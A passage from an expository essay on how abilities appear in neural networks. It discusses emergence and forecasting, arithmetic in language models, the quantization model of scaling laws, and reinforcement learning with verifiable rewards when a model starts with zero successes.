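Another of their experiments shows this kind of choice more directly. Transformers learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. The rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." On sentences like this, most of the 80 six-layer models scored 100% because they moved the main auxiliary, while some scored 0% because they had learned the other rule and consistently moved the first. The training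 questions didn't favour either rule, although other sentences in the training text did.

Zhao and colleagues also found clusters on MMLU. They took Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion weights, reset its last attention layer and its output layer with 80 different seeds, and trained it further on news mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the text, some runs scored close to 0% because they did not produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions. The others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The clusters therefore differed mainly in answer format, not in knowledge of the subjects. If the models of Du and colleagues had similar trouble connecting letters with answers, part of their MMLU threshold reflects when they learned to do so. In both cases, the rise in exam score would look like a new capability when the model had acquired only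 the last component it needed to show what it knew.

### Forecasting a jump

The clusters also matter for prediction. Wei and colleagues could not use the loss to predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues recommended continuous measures and larger tests, which should help if a steadily improving *q* causes the jump. But if a task has the kind of loss threshold that Du and colleagues describe, models with a loss above it all score at chance, so forecasters cannot extrapolate from their scores.

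Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast needs both the probability that a training run succeeds and the performance of successful runs. In the invented example, someone who had trained many models at each of the first three sizes would see the share of successes rise from 10% to 45%, and could expect the typical run to succeed soon as size increased. Training only one model per size would give little warning. The method is hard to apply to very large models, where a warning would matter most, because nobody can afford hundreds of runs at that size. Zhao and colleagues used small networks and partly reset ones.

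Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2024 approach that needs less compute. Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine trained models specifically on a task that had shown a jump, and the ability then appeared at a smaller scale. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that smaller models may have the capacity for the ability and lack only enough examples of it in ordinary text.

### Partial credit in a sum

The smooth measures show that models scoring zero on whole answers were learning something useful, but not that they already had a method for adding. For example, a network could add each column correctly but never carry. With random digits, it would get the units digit right every time, the tens digit 55% of the time and the next two digits about half the time. On average, it would get 64% of the last four digits right, compared with 10% for guessing, and it would get all four right in about one sum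 in six. Its edit distance would have improved steadily while it learned to add columns, even though it still couldn't carry, which is an essential part of the method.

Language models do pick up such fragments. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) tested Meta's Llama 2 models on 592 × 392. The models with 7 and 13 billion weights predicted the first digit of the answer correctly and with confidence. A rough estimate may have been enough, since 600 × 400 is 240,000, which has the same first digit as the correct product, 232,064. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that accuracy on arithmetic is closely tied to how often the numbers occur in text, which suggests that models don't rely only on a general method.

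A model that adds well may still use more than one method. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examines how Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, adds numbers of different lengths, and concludes that the model did not learn general rules for addition. The ability to add may therefore be several abilities, each with its own first instance.

Partly correct answers matter because training rewards the correct digits. The pretraining loss for an answer is the sum of the surprises at its tokens, not exact-match accuracy, so if each digit is a token, the model gets credit for each digit separately. When *q*, the probability of getting each digit right, rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in a five-digit answer, exact-match accuracy rises only from 3% to 8%, but the total surprise falls from 3.5 to 2.6. The gradient can improve the tens digit even while the model gets the hundreds digit wrong.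 Lenski and colleagues had to reward simpler functions separately to provide partial credit for EQU, but in addition problems the digits of the answer already provide it.

The argument that gradient-based training cannot produce a first instance therefore fails for the step from getting some digits right to getting whole sums right. The long stretch of zero scores came from the test, which gave no credit for partly correct sums, and not from the training signal. But the difficulty remains for single digits, because at some point in training the model's prediction of a middle digit must first become better than one in ten, which requires combining at least two digits of the input. Results from finished models of different sizes cannot show how this happens. The circuit for modular addition grew gradually, but in the Pythia runs even the probability of the correct token rose sharply, so measuring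 answers token by token does not remove every jump.

### Arithmetic in later models

Models much smaller than GPT-3 now do simple arithmetic almost perfectly. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 solved 100% of a set of simple additions and subtractions without any special training in arithmetic. The models in that study process different digit positions along separate internal pathways, even when they read several digits as one token. This fits the idea that training can improve accuracy on one digit without improving it on the others.

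Long sums remained difficult for the leading models of 2025. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 addition problems of each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. One model could run code and did much better than the rest. The other six fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew longer, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results do not cover the newest generation.

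Two kinds of mistake accounted for 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude's and 92% of Gemini's. In one kind, the model shifted a number by a few places before adding. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the numbers' digit count was a multiple of three. This suggests that the shifts come partly from how the model splits numbers into tokens.

The other kind of error was a wrong carry in a close case, where the model carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when it added up to 10. Models write the answer from left to right, so they have to predict carries from columns they have not yet written.

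Bie and colleagues found that carrying errors were largely independent. If a model gets each close case wrong with probability *p*, it gets all *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Schaeffer and colleagues use the same formula, but here *n* counts close cases instead of digits. With random digits, roughly one column in five is a close case. A model that errs on 2% of them would avoid carrying errors in about 93% of 20-digit sums but only 68% of 100-digit ones. Its accuracy would decline with length even though its error rate on each close case stayed the same.

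How much a model is allowed to write before answering can affect its accuracy more than its size does. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested models at different reasoning settings and counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. GPT-5 solved 14.2% of multiplication problems with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved less, from 20.6% to 42.2%. Testing GPT-5 only on direct answers would have missed its ability to multiply such numbers reliably by working through the steps.

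## How many separate skills can add up to a smooth loss curve

Individual abilities sometimes appear suddenly, but a language model's average loss improves very smoothly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of training data and the computation used for training. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, while details such as the network's depth or width made little difference. Under a power law, multiplying the size by a fixed factor always reduces the loss by the same percentage. The exponent for model size was 0.076, so a model ten times as large has a loss about 16% lower.

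### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. Their model rests on three assumptions:

1. A network has either learned a skill or not, with nothing in between.
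2. It learns the most useful skills first.
3. The frequencies with which text requires the skills follow a power law.

In the simplest version, every token needs exactly one skill. The share of tokens that need the *k*-th skill is

*p*ₖ = *C* / *k*^(α+1)

where *C* makes the shares add up to 1. Until the network learns a skill, each token that needs it costs an extra *b* nats (the unit of surprise when the logarithm is natural). After the network has learned the first *n* skills, the extra loss that remains is *b* times the combined share of all the later ones. An area under a curve closely approximates that sum:

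extra loss ≈ *bC* × ∫ₙ^∞ *k*^(−(α+1)) d*k* = (*bC*/α) × *n*^(−α)

The extra loss therefore falls as a power of the number of skills learned. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, a network with ten times as many weights can learn ten times as many skills, so the extra loss also falls as a power of network size, with the same exponent, α.

Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it. The number of skills that reach this minimum grows as the amount of data to the power 1/(α+1), so the loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponent α/(α+1). The exponent for training steps is the same if the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

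### The size of one step

Suppose that predicting one token in 100,000 requires a certain skill, and that learning it lowers the loss on each such token by 2 nats. The probability of the right token then rises about 7.4-fold, for example from 10% to 74%, but the average loss falls by only 2/100,000, or 0.00002. On a graph 1,000 pixels high that covers a loss range of 1, fifty such skills would move the curve by one pixel. Noise also hides the drop. If the loss varies by about 3 nats from token to token, the average over a batch of two million tokens fluctuates by about 0.002, a hundred times the drop from one skill.

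Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in the Pythia models. With that value, a skill that one token in 100,000 needs would be roughly the 4,000th on the list. If the network had learned every skill up to that one, about 48% of tokens would still need a skill it had not learned. Halving the remaining extra loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills.

Training can still act on a skill this rare. A batch of two million tokens contains about 20 that need it, and the gradient reflects any small change in the weights that would improve those predictions.

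### Five hundred parity tasks

Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on data they had built to fit it. They combined 500 sparse parity tasks, each with its own set of three relevant bits out of 100, and marked every input with the number of the task to solve. The frequency of the *k*-th task was proportional to 1/*k*^1.4, so a batch of 20,000 examples contained about 6,900 of the most common task and about one of the rarest.

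The networks had one hidden layer. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, as it does when a network learns a single parity rule. The drops came at different times, generally earlier for more frequent tasks, and the total loss fell smoothly. Larger networks learned more of the tasks, as did networks trained on more data, and each task had a rough threshold of data or network size below which the networks did not learn it.

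The exponents matched the model's predictions less well. The model predicts that the loss falls with training steps at an exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45. One reason is that a task one tenth as common took only about 6.5 times as long to learn, instead of the expected ten. That alone would raise the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. Having only 500 tasks probably steepened the curve further, since a network that has learned them all has no loss left.

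The experiment shows that hundreds of separate jumps can add up to a smooth power law. It cannot show that language works this way, because the researchers built the separate tasks and their frequencies into the data.

### Single tokens in Pythia

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for seven Pythia language models, which ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion weights (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). They call a token monogenic if its loss dropped at one particular model size, and polygenic if it improved at several sizes, as most did. The terms come from genetics, where they describe traits that depend on one gene or on many.

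This vocabulary makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a sharp drop counts as one skill and a gradual decline as several. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the hypothesis when they classify the curves this way. They also accept that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one run per size. Zhao and colleagues later found large differences between seeds in small transformers, which makes this a serious concern.

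The losses also did not fall into two groups, one for learned skills and one for unlearned ones, as they did in the parity experiment. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them. But most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats.

The researchers also tried to identify the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently, calculated a separate gradient for each and grouped tokens with similar gradients. They reasoned that if two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their losses should depend on the same weights. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing different numbers that each continued a sequence.

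If the frequencies of skills explain the scaling law, the sizes of these groups should fall with their rank at a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is weak support, though Michaud and colleagues found it encouraging. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to an α of 0.24, which means that halving the extra loss would take about 18 times as many skills, rather than 4,200 times as many. On the parity tasks, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

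If α is 0.083, the exponent for training steps should be about 0.077, but the values measured from Pythia's training curves were between 0.037 and 0.06.

### Hidden breakthroughs in training curves

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for jumps within single training runs, without deciding beforehand which skills to look for. Separating the loss by token is not enough for this, because one token may need several skills. They therefore also separated it by direction, meaning a fixed combination of changes to all the weights. Their method, POLCA, has three steps:

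1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in which the loss surface curves most sharply, leaving out directions already found.
2. Between checkpoints, multiply the distance that the weights moved along each direction by the slope of each token's loss in that direction, and add a small correction for curvature. The result estimates how much that movement changed the token's loss.
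3. Add up these changes over time, then group tokens whose curves for the same direction have similar shapes.

Suppose the weights move by 0.1 along a direction where a token's loss has a slope of −2, and by 0.05 along another where the slope is 3. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.15. The token's ordinary loss falls by only 0.05, which hides most of the improvement along the first direction.

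The researchers tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the digits of the answers by their ordinary loss curves, they could tell the digit positions apart but not which digits received a carry. In the best group, 51% of the digits received a carry, about the rate for hundreds digits in general. When they used POLCA, 97% of the digits in the best group did.

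Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description, such as "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. They report sudden changes in such groups along single directions, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

Their count of hidden breakthroughs is less convincing. In the addition model, 36% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But they date a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most sharply, and every curve has such a point, however gentle the bend. So the 36% is the share of groups whose sharpest bend came late, whether or not they changed abruptly.

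The choice of directions also matters. With random directions, the best group still had 90% carries, but only 3% of groups had a late breakthrough. The separation of carrying from other skills is therefore more robust than the number of breakthroughs. Both models were small, and the method needs very frequent checkpoints, which take a lot of resources for large models.

Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that when a breakthrough appears, the model either knows the concept or does not, with little partial knowledge in between. A steep curve alone is not enough evidence for this, because the two-weight network also has a steep curve but learns gradually.

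### Whether the skills are separate

The quantization model adds up the benefits of skills as if each were independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that this leaves the ways skills depend on one another and combine largely unexplored. Michaud and colleagues had already conceded that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic. Skills also competed in the Wikipedia model. Along one direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the preceding noun moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases, such as items in a list.

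Even unrelated skills can affect each other's timing. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two parity tasks, one of which appeared a tenth as often as the other. The network began to improve quickly on the rarer task only after it had learned the common one. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, although its gradient was a tenth as strong.

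They attribute this to the training method. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, rescales the step for each weight. In the extreme case, it uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose a common skill contributes 10 to the entry for some weight and a rare skill contributes −1. The total is 9, so the weight moves in the direction that suits the common skill. Once the network has learned that skill, only the −1 remains, and the weight takes an equally large step the other way.

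In a simplified mathematical version, sign-only training delayed the second skill by a constant amount, however rare the skill was. With ordinary gradient descent, the delay was roughly inversely proportional to the skill's frequency, as the quantization model assumes. Adam's delay fell in between. Michaud and colleagues used Adam in their parity experiment, which may be why the rare tasks took less time than they had predicted.

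### Whether each skill arrives whole

A smooth power law is compatible with jumps but does not require them. Suppose the frequency of the *k*-th skill is proportional to 1/*k*² and the skill takes *k*² units of time to learn. In one case, the network learns it all at once at time *k*². In the other, the extra loss on that skill shrinks steadily from the start, like the error of the one-weight network, and has fallen to 37% by time *k*². The total extra loss is then:

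| Time | Every skill arrives in one jump | Every skill improves gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.061% | 0.054% |

Both columns fall tenfold whenever the time increases a hundredfold. The exponent comes from the frequencies of the skills, so the total curve cannot show whether the network learned any of them suddenly.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) treats the quantization model as a limiting case of a broader theory in which networks learn skills gradually and in parallel, rather than finishing one before starting the next. Michaud and colleagues say universal discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. They grant that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than many tokens that each need several skills.

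A sudden drop in the loss on one task also doesn't show whether the skill was learned suddenly. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually build internal features before they suddenly master a whole task. The models were never trained on the same data twice, so this is not grokking. If the features count as part of the skill, the models acquired it gradually, even though their performance jumped.

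### Other routes to the same power law

Several theories derive the same power law from the growth of individual features. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) shows that many curves, each with a plateau and a sharp drop, can add up to a power law if they unfold on different timescales. The sum is smooth only if there are many tasks. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) points out that step-like curves can add up to any curve that never rises. Getting a power law requires assuming one in the data, as the quantization model does in its third assumption.

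*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the quantization model to training that repeats the same text. Repetition adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the quantization model to analyse how a change of architecture could affect scaling. It shows that skills can differ randomly in how many weights they need without changing the scaling exponent. These derivations make the quantization model more flexible, but they start from its assumptions, so they provide no independent evidence for separate skills.

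*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers a competing explanation that does not depend on the order in which a network learns skills. It assumes that a language model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. For random directions, the average squared overlap is one divided by the number of dimensions. Doubling the dimensions therefore halves the interference, and in the paper's toy model it also halves the loss. This result holds for many distributions of feature frequency. The paper also reports strong overlap in four families of open language models, whose losses fit the theory.

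If the theory is right, the exponent for model size mostly reflects geometry, and we cannot use it to infer how often text requires each skill. Separate skills could still appear one after another during training, since the theory concerns differences in model size. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still poses the origin of the power law and its exponent as a question for theory.

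### How a single skill begins

The quantization model assumes that a network has a skill once it has enough weights, examples or training steps, but does not explain how the network first acquires it. In the parity experiment, that explanation has to come from the slopes that lead towards each individual parity rule, and adding up 500 rules does not help to provide it.

Yoonsoo Nam and colleagues proposed a version in 2024 that does describe how each skill grows. According to *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025), the sudden gains in this version come from layers multiplying one another, as in the two-weight network. But the skill functions are already built into the model, so training only has to strengthen them. The model therefore explains why a skill can seem to appear suddenly, but not how the network came to have the function.

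Skills that depend on others may have precursors. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from checkpoints that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and evidence that broad training can supply what a narrow skill requires. In such cases, a skill's frequency is not enough to predict when it will appear, because a common skill may not appear until the model learns a rarer one it depends on.

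## Reinforcement learning that starts from zero successes

When a language model trains on text, the text supplies the correct next token even if the model would almost never have produced it, so a single example can push the model towards something new. Reinforcement learning supplies no correct answer and can only make the model's own attempts at a task, called rollouts, more or less likely according to the reward each one earned. Behaviour that occurs in none of the rollouts earns no reward, which is Skinner's problem of the first instance.

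Developers apply this training to models already trained on text, mostly using tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code that passes a set of tests. Researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It resembles selection more closely than other common forms of gradient-based training do, because it too can favour only variants that have already appeared.

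### How a rare success grows

Suppose a model has a single adjustable score, which sets the probability *p* that it gives the right answer. Supervised training, which shows the model the right answer, raises the score at the rate 1 − *p*. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else raises it, on average, at the rate *p*(1 − *p*). The extra factor of *p* is there because the model has to sample the right answer before training can reinforce it. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, supervised training raises the score 10,000 times as fast as reinforcement learning does.

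A rise in the score changes *p* by a further factor of *p*(1 − *p*), which gives

supervised training: d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)²
reinforcement learning: d*p*/d*t* = *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Raising the probability of success from 1 in 10,000 to one half takes about 10 units of time with supervised training and about 10,000 with reinforcement learning. The equation for reinforcement learning is the same as the one for a head's share of attention, so it produces the same long wait and abrupt rise.

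A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, so a correct answer never has a probability of exactly zero, unlike a variant that is missing from a population. This helps little in practice, because a training run samples only a few of the answers the model could give rather than averaging over all of them. When successes are rare, nearly all of its updates include no correct answer.

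### When every rollout fails

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that dates from 2024, samples a group of *G* rollouts for each problem and compares them with one another. The advantage of rollout *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / (σ + ε)

where *r*ᵢ is its reward, *r̄* is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training then changes the weights to make each rollout more or less likely in proportion to its advantage.

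In a group of 16 rollouts with one success, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the success has an advantage of 3.87 and each failure has an advantage of −0.26. Training makes the successful rollout much more likely and each failed one slightly less likely. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the gradient. The same happens if all 16 succeed.

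The probability that a group gives no such gradient is *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes. For groups of 16:

| Success rate | Groups with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 99% | 15% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |

At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one group in 625 contains a success. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) calls problems in this state "cliff" prompts, and *LatentRevise* (2026) calls the state the "zero-hit" regime.

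Groups without a gradient are common even on fairly easy problems. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups of four rollouts while training a 9-billion-parameter model on arithmetic word problems, and 69% of the groups, including those in which every answer was right, gave no gradient. The paper proposes scoring each rollout against a fixed standard instead of the group's average, which penalizes a failure even when the whole group fails. It proves that, on average, this raises the chance that a group contains a success.

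Penalising failures cannot do much when successes are extremely rare. Making one wrong answer less likely makes all the other answers more likely, and nearly all of those are also wrong. In the model with a single score, penalising failures still gives an average push of *p*(1 − *p*) towards the right answer.

### Searching a graph

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested several remedies on a task that a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 1.5 billion weights, could not do at all. The model reads a list of connections between numbered points, which form a star with branches leading out from the centre, and has to write out the path from the centre to a given end point. The hard version has ten branches of length ten. The model made five attempts at each problem.

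A model that followed a random branch to its end would be right one time in ten, and about 41% of its groups of five would include a success. Qwen never succeeded during training, so it evidently could not reliably follow even a random branch to its end.

Prakash and Buvanesh compared four methods:

- **Dr. GRPO** is a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.
- **VinePPO** gives credit to individual steps. It starts new rollouts from just before and just after a step, and credits the step with the change in their success rate.
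- **Progress Rewards** also credits steps in this way, but it takes the new rollouts from a second model, the prover, and adds the result to the reward for the final answer.
- **Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning** aims for at least one success among several attempts, which should encourage more varied attempts.

All four methods stayed at zero successes. The researchers limited each experiment to 24 hours or 1,000 training iterations, though they gave the two methods that assign credit to individual steps about five times as long as the others. The code probably worked, because all four methods learned an easier version with three branches of length three, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%.

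VinePPO failed because it rewards each step by the change in success rate, which is zero when no rollout succeeds from either before or after the step. Progress Rewards has the same weakness when the prover also fails, so Prakash and Buvanesh tried two stronger provers that could solve many of the hard graphs. With these provers, about half or more of the step rewards were nonzero, but the model still did not learn and often ended up repeating characters or words. The researchers suspect that the provers worked too differently from the model being trained. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning also drove the model into repetition, because it penalised failures very heavily when nearly everything failed. A stronger constraint on how much the model could change kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

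### Adding easier graphs

Of the remedies tried, only changing the training problems worked. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the hard graphs with an equal number of graphs with five branches of length five, which the model could occasionally solve. The model then learned to solve the hard graphs as well, using ordinary Dr. GRPO and a reward only for complete success.

Adding some kinds of easier graphs did not help. When the added graphs had just two branches, the model often explored two branches and then answered, even on graphs with ten branches. When the added graphs had five branches of length two, it looked up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack from a wrong branch. In both cases it solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. Mixing all three easier kinds with the hard graphs worked, so the researchers recommend including every available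 level of difficulty when nobody knows which will transfer.

The clearest evidence about the first instance comes from one of the stronger provers, which solved about 65% of the hard graphs after reinforcement learning on only graphs with five branches of length five. It had never received a reward for a hard graph, so selection among attempts at hard graphs cannot explain this success.

This route depends on all problems sharing the same weights. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* notes that, under standard GRPO, a problem with no successes can become solvable only through weight changes that come from training on other problems. Following a branch to its end and going back to try another are precursor skills that help on both smaller and larger graphs, and the model is rewarded for them on the smaller ones.

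Prakash and Buvanesh tested one model on one artificial task, and they acknowledge that it is unclear whether the result carries over to mathematics or programming. The approach also requires an easier version of the task that the model already solves occasionally.

### Programming a toy factory

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, also started with zero successes, but they overcame this with a graded reward. Their main task comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for describing the factories, so no model could have seen programs in it before. A program can remove a colour from the front of a tape, route the robot according to that colour, and add a colour to the end. In the HAS family of problems, the program has to accept the robots whose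 tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 4 billion weights, solved none of the HAS problems in 128 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for passing every test, made no progress. The researchers then trained in two stages, with 48 problems and 16 rollouts for each at every step:

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. This share rose and then levelled off, while the share of programs that passed every test stayed below 0.01%.
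2. The researchers then rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% did so. Then the share rose suddenly to nearly 100%, and the trained model solved all the test problems.

The second stage had very few successes to learn from at first. If one program in 10,000 passed every test, 768 rollouts per step would produce a success about once every 13 steps, or about 35 times in 450 steps. The model presumably succeeded even less often under plain GRPO.

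Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking and attribute it to the discovery of a key strategy. It differs from grokking in the original sense because even the training reward stays near zero before the rise. The sudden rise also doesn't show that the strategy was discovered at that moment. In the model with a single score, the probability of a success that was present from the start also grows too slowly to notice for a long time and then rises abruptly. Examining the few successful programs from the plateau would help show whether the final strategy was already in use.

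The same pattern appeared with another model, with 14 billion weights, and on other programming tasks. However, the published settings list only one seed, so the wait of 450 steps could vary a good deal between runs. The researchers tried to shorten this wait. Mixing earlier successful programs back into the groups made the rise come sooner but slowed the improvement afterwards. Adding the failed tests to the model's input in the middle of an attempt also made the rise come sooner, but it made training less stable.

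The graded reward failed on a harder family called PREPEND, where the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and no program ever passed them all. For HAS, easier problems could replace the graded reward, but only if they were of the right kind. After some basic training, practice on recognising repeated colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of HAS, while about equally difficult practice on reading the colours as binary numbers did not.

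### Where partial credit comes from

Both experiments tried to reward progress short of success, but they measured progress differently. In Manufactoria, the tests run on the program the model wrote. One wrong program might pass six tests out of ten and another four, so GRPO has a difference to learn from even when every program in the group is wrong. The rewards for simpler logic functions served the same purpose in Avida.

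VinePPO credits each step according to how much it improves the chance of complete success, so it gives no credit when no attempt has succeeded. A closer equivalent to the Manufactoria reward would score a path by how many of its points are correct. Prakash and Buvanesh did not test such a reward, so their experiment does not show that graded rewards fail on graph search.

A reward can also vary between failed attempts without leading the model towards a solution, as happened with the stronger provers and the PREPEND family. In Manufactoria, a program that accepts every robot passes every test in which accepting is correct, whatever the pattern. Programs can therefore earn some reward without making progress towards a solution, which may be why the share of tests passed soon levelled off. This would also explain why training had to switch to the stricter reward. The graded reward brought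 the model close enough to succeed occasionally, but only the stricter reward favoured those successes over programs that passed most of the tests.

Partial credit can help even when the model's success rate starts well above zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion weights to answer questions using a search tool. Before training, 9% of its answers exactly matched the correct answers. The researchers compared a reward for exact matches with two that also gave credit for partly correct answers. The exact-match reward produced the worst results with all three seeds, even when the models were scored only on exact matches. The researchers suspect the cause was that this reward too often gave every answer in a group the same value, but they did not establish this.

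### Whether training creates skills or sharpens them

Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for the second view. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by a measure called pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. For a problem with success rate *p*, the expected value is

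pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given a single attempt at each problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that a trained model could.

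Both results can be true at once. Suppose the original model solves each problem in 5% of attempts. Training raises the rate to 90% on half the problems and lowers it to 0.1% on the rest. The expected share of problems solved then rises from 5% to 45% with one attempt per problem, but falls from nearly 100% to 61% with 256 attempts.

GRPO is likely to make a model lose solutions that it finds only rarely. Yue and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per problem in their training runs. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a group of eight contains a success only about 3% of the time, so training rarely reinforces the solution while it keeps changing the shared weights to suit problems that the model solves more often. Raising the number of rollouts to 32 slightly improved pass@*k*, but the original model still scored higher at large *k*.

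Yue and colleagues also measured how unlikely the trained model's solutions were under the original model. They used perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average negative log probability per token. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity, like those the original model was most likely to write, and they concluded that the original model could already produce these solutions.

This is weak evidence, partly because it comes from only two problems, and partly because perplexity averages over all the tokens and can hide a few very unlikely ones. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and the original model gives each one a probability of 95%. The perplexity is 1.05. If ten of the tokens have a probability of only 1% instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.10, but the solution becomes about 10²⁰ times less likely.

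Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. The distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested did better than the original at every number of attempts. This is expected from the difference between the two kinds of gradient, since distillation is supervised training and can teach a model solutions it would hardly ever sample.

The strongest reply is the Manufactoria experiment, in which a model went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving every test problem, without being given solutions from a stronger model. Sun and colleagues argue that large mixed collections of problems hide such changes, because training rarely returns to any one hard problem and the easier ones dominate the average. Their result shows that reinforcement learning can move a model well beyond what it could do before, although Yue and colleagues' results show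 that training with ordinary rewards on ordinary problems often does not.

### New combinations of old skills

Other replies concern tasks that combine familiar parts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They described each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than in training and problems whose trees had new shapes. The models learned to solve problems with shallow, balanced trees before those with deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

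In *RL Grokking Recipe*, models trained on bouncing-ball simulations with one complication at a time, such as gravity or a moving container, could often write programs that handled two at once. On several such combinations, their programs passed all the tests 60% to 70% of the time, compared with almost never before training. The models remained near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as balls that follow a perfectly repeating path. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found less transfer in mathematics. Training improved separate skills but did not help at all with some combinations of them, such as problems involving both greatest common divisors and the roots of polynomials. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs combine more easily because a programmer can merge their parts without inventing a new line of reasoning.

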